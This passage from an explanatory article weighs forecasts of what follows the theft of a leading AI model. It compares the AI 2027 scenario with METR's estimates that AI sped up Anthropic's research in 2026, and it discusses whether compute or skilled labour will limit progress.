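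None of these people has a record of forecasting what follows the theft of a leading model, because no such theft is publicly known. Their records of forecasting AI progress are a weaker guide. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario that got many things wrong but foresaw chain-of-thought reasoning (models that work through a problem in written steps), controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland, his co-author, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. In July 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland's group pushed back its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half.

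So far *AI 2027* has been roughly right about the speed of AI research. METR's figures suggest that by October 2026 AI alone had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. If half of progress comes from compute that grows at its usual rate, algorithmic progress was about 2.6 times as fast. In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 2 times as fast with the last version of Agent-1 and 3 times as fast with Agent-2 in January 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts reality several months ahead of the scenario. Dean's forecast that China would stay about six months behind until the theft also fits the measured lags, though the theft is not due until 2027.

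Some cautious forecasters did worse. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic was also cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, contrasts the company's August statement that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" with a private version in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible.

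The main remaining disagreement is over what will limit research once models can do most of the work. If experiments need more compute than the recipient has, a stolen model will shorten the recipient's lag for a while but leave the originator ahead. If skilled labour is the limit, thousands of copies of the stolen model could make up for much of what the recipient lacks. METR saw no evidence that compute or any other bottleneck would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.
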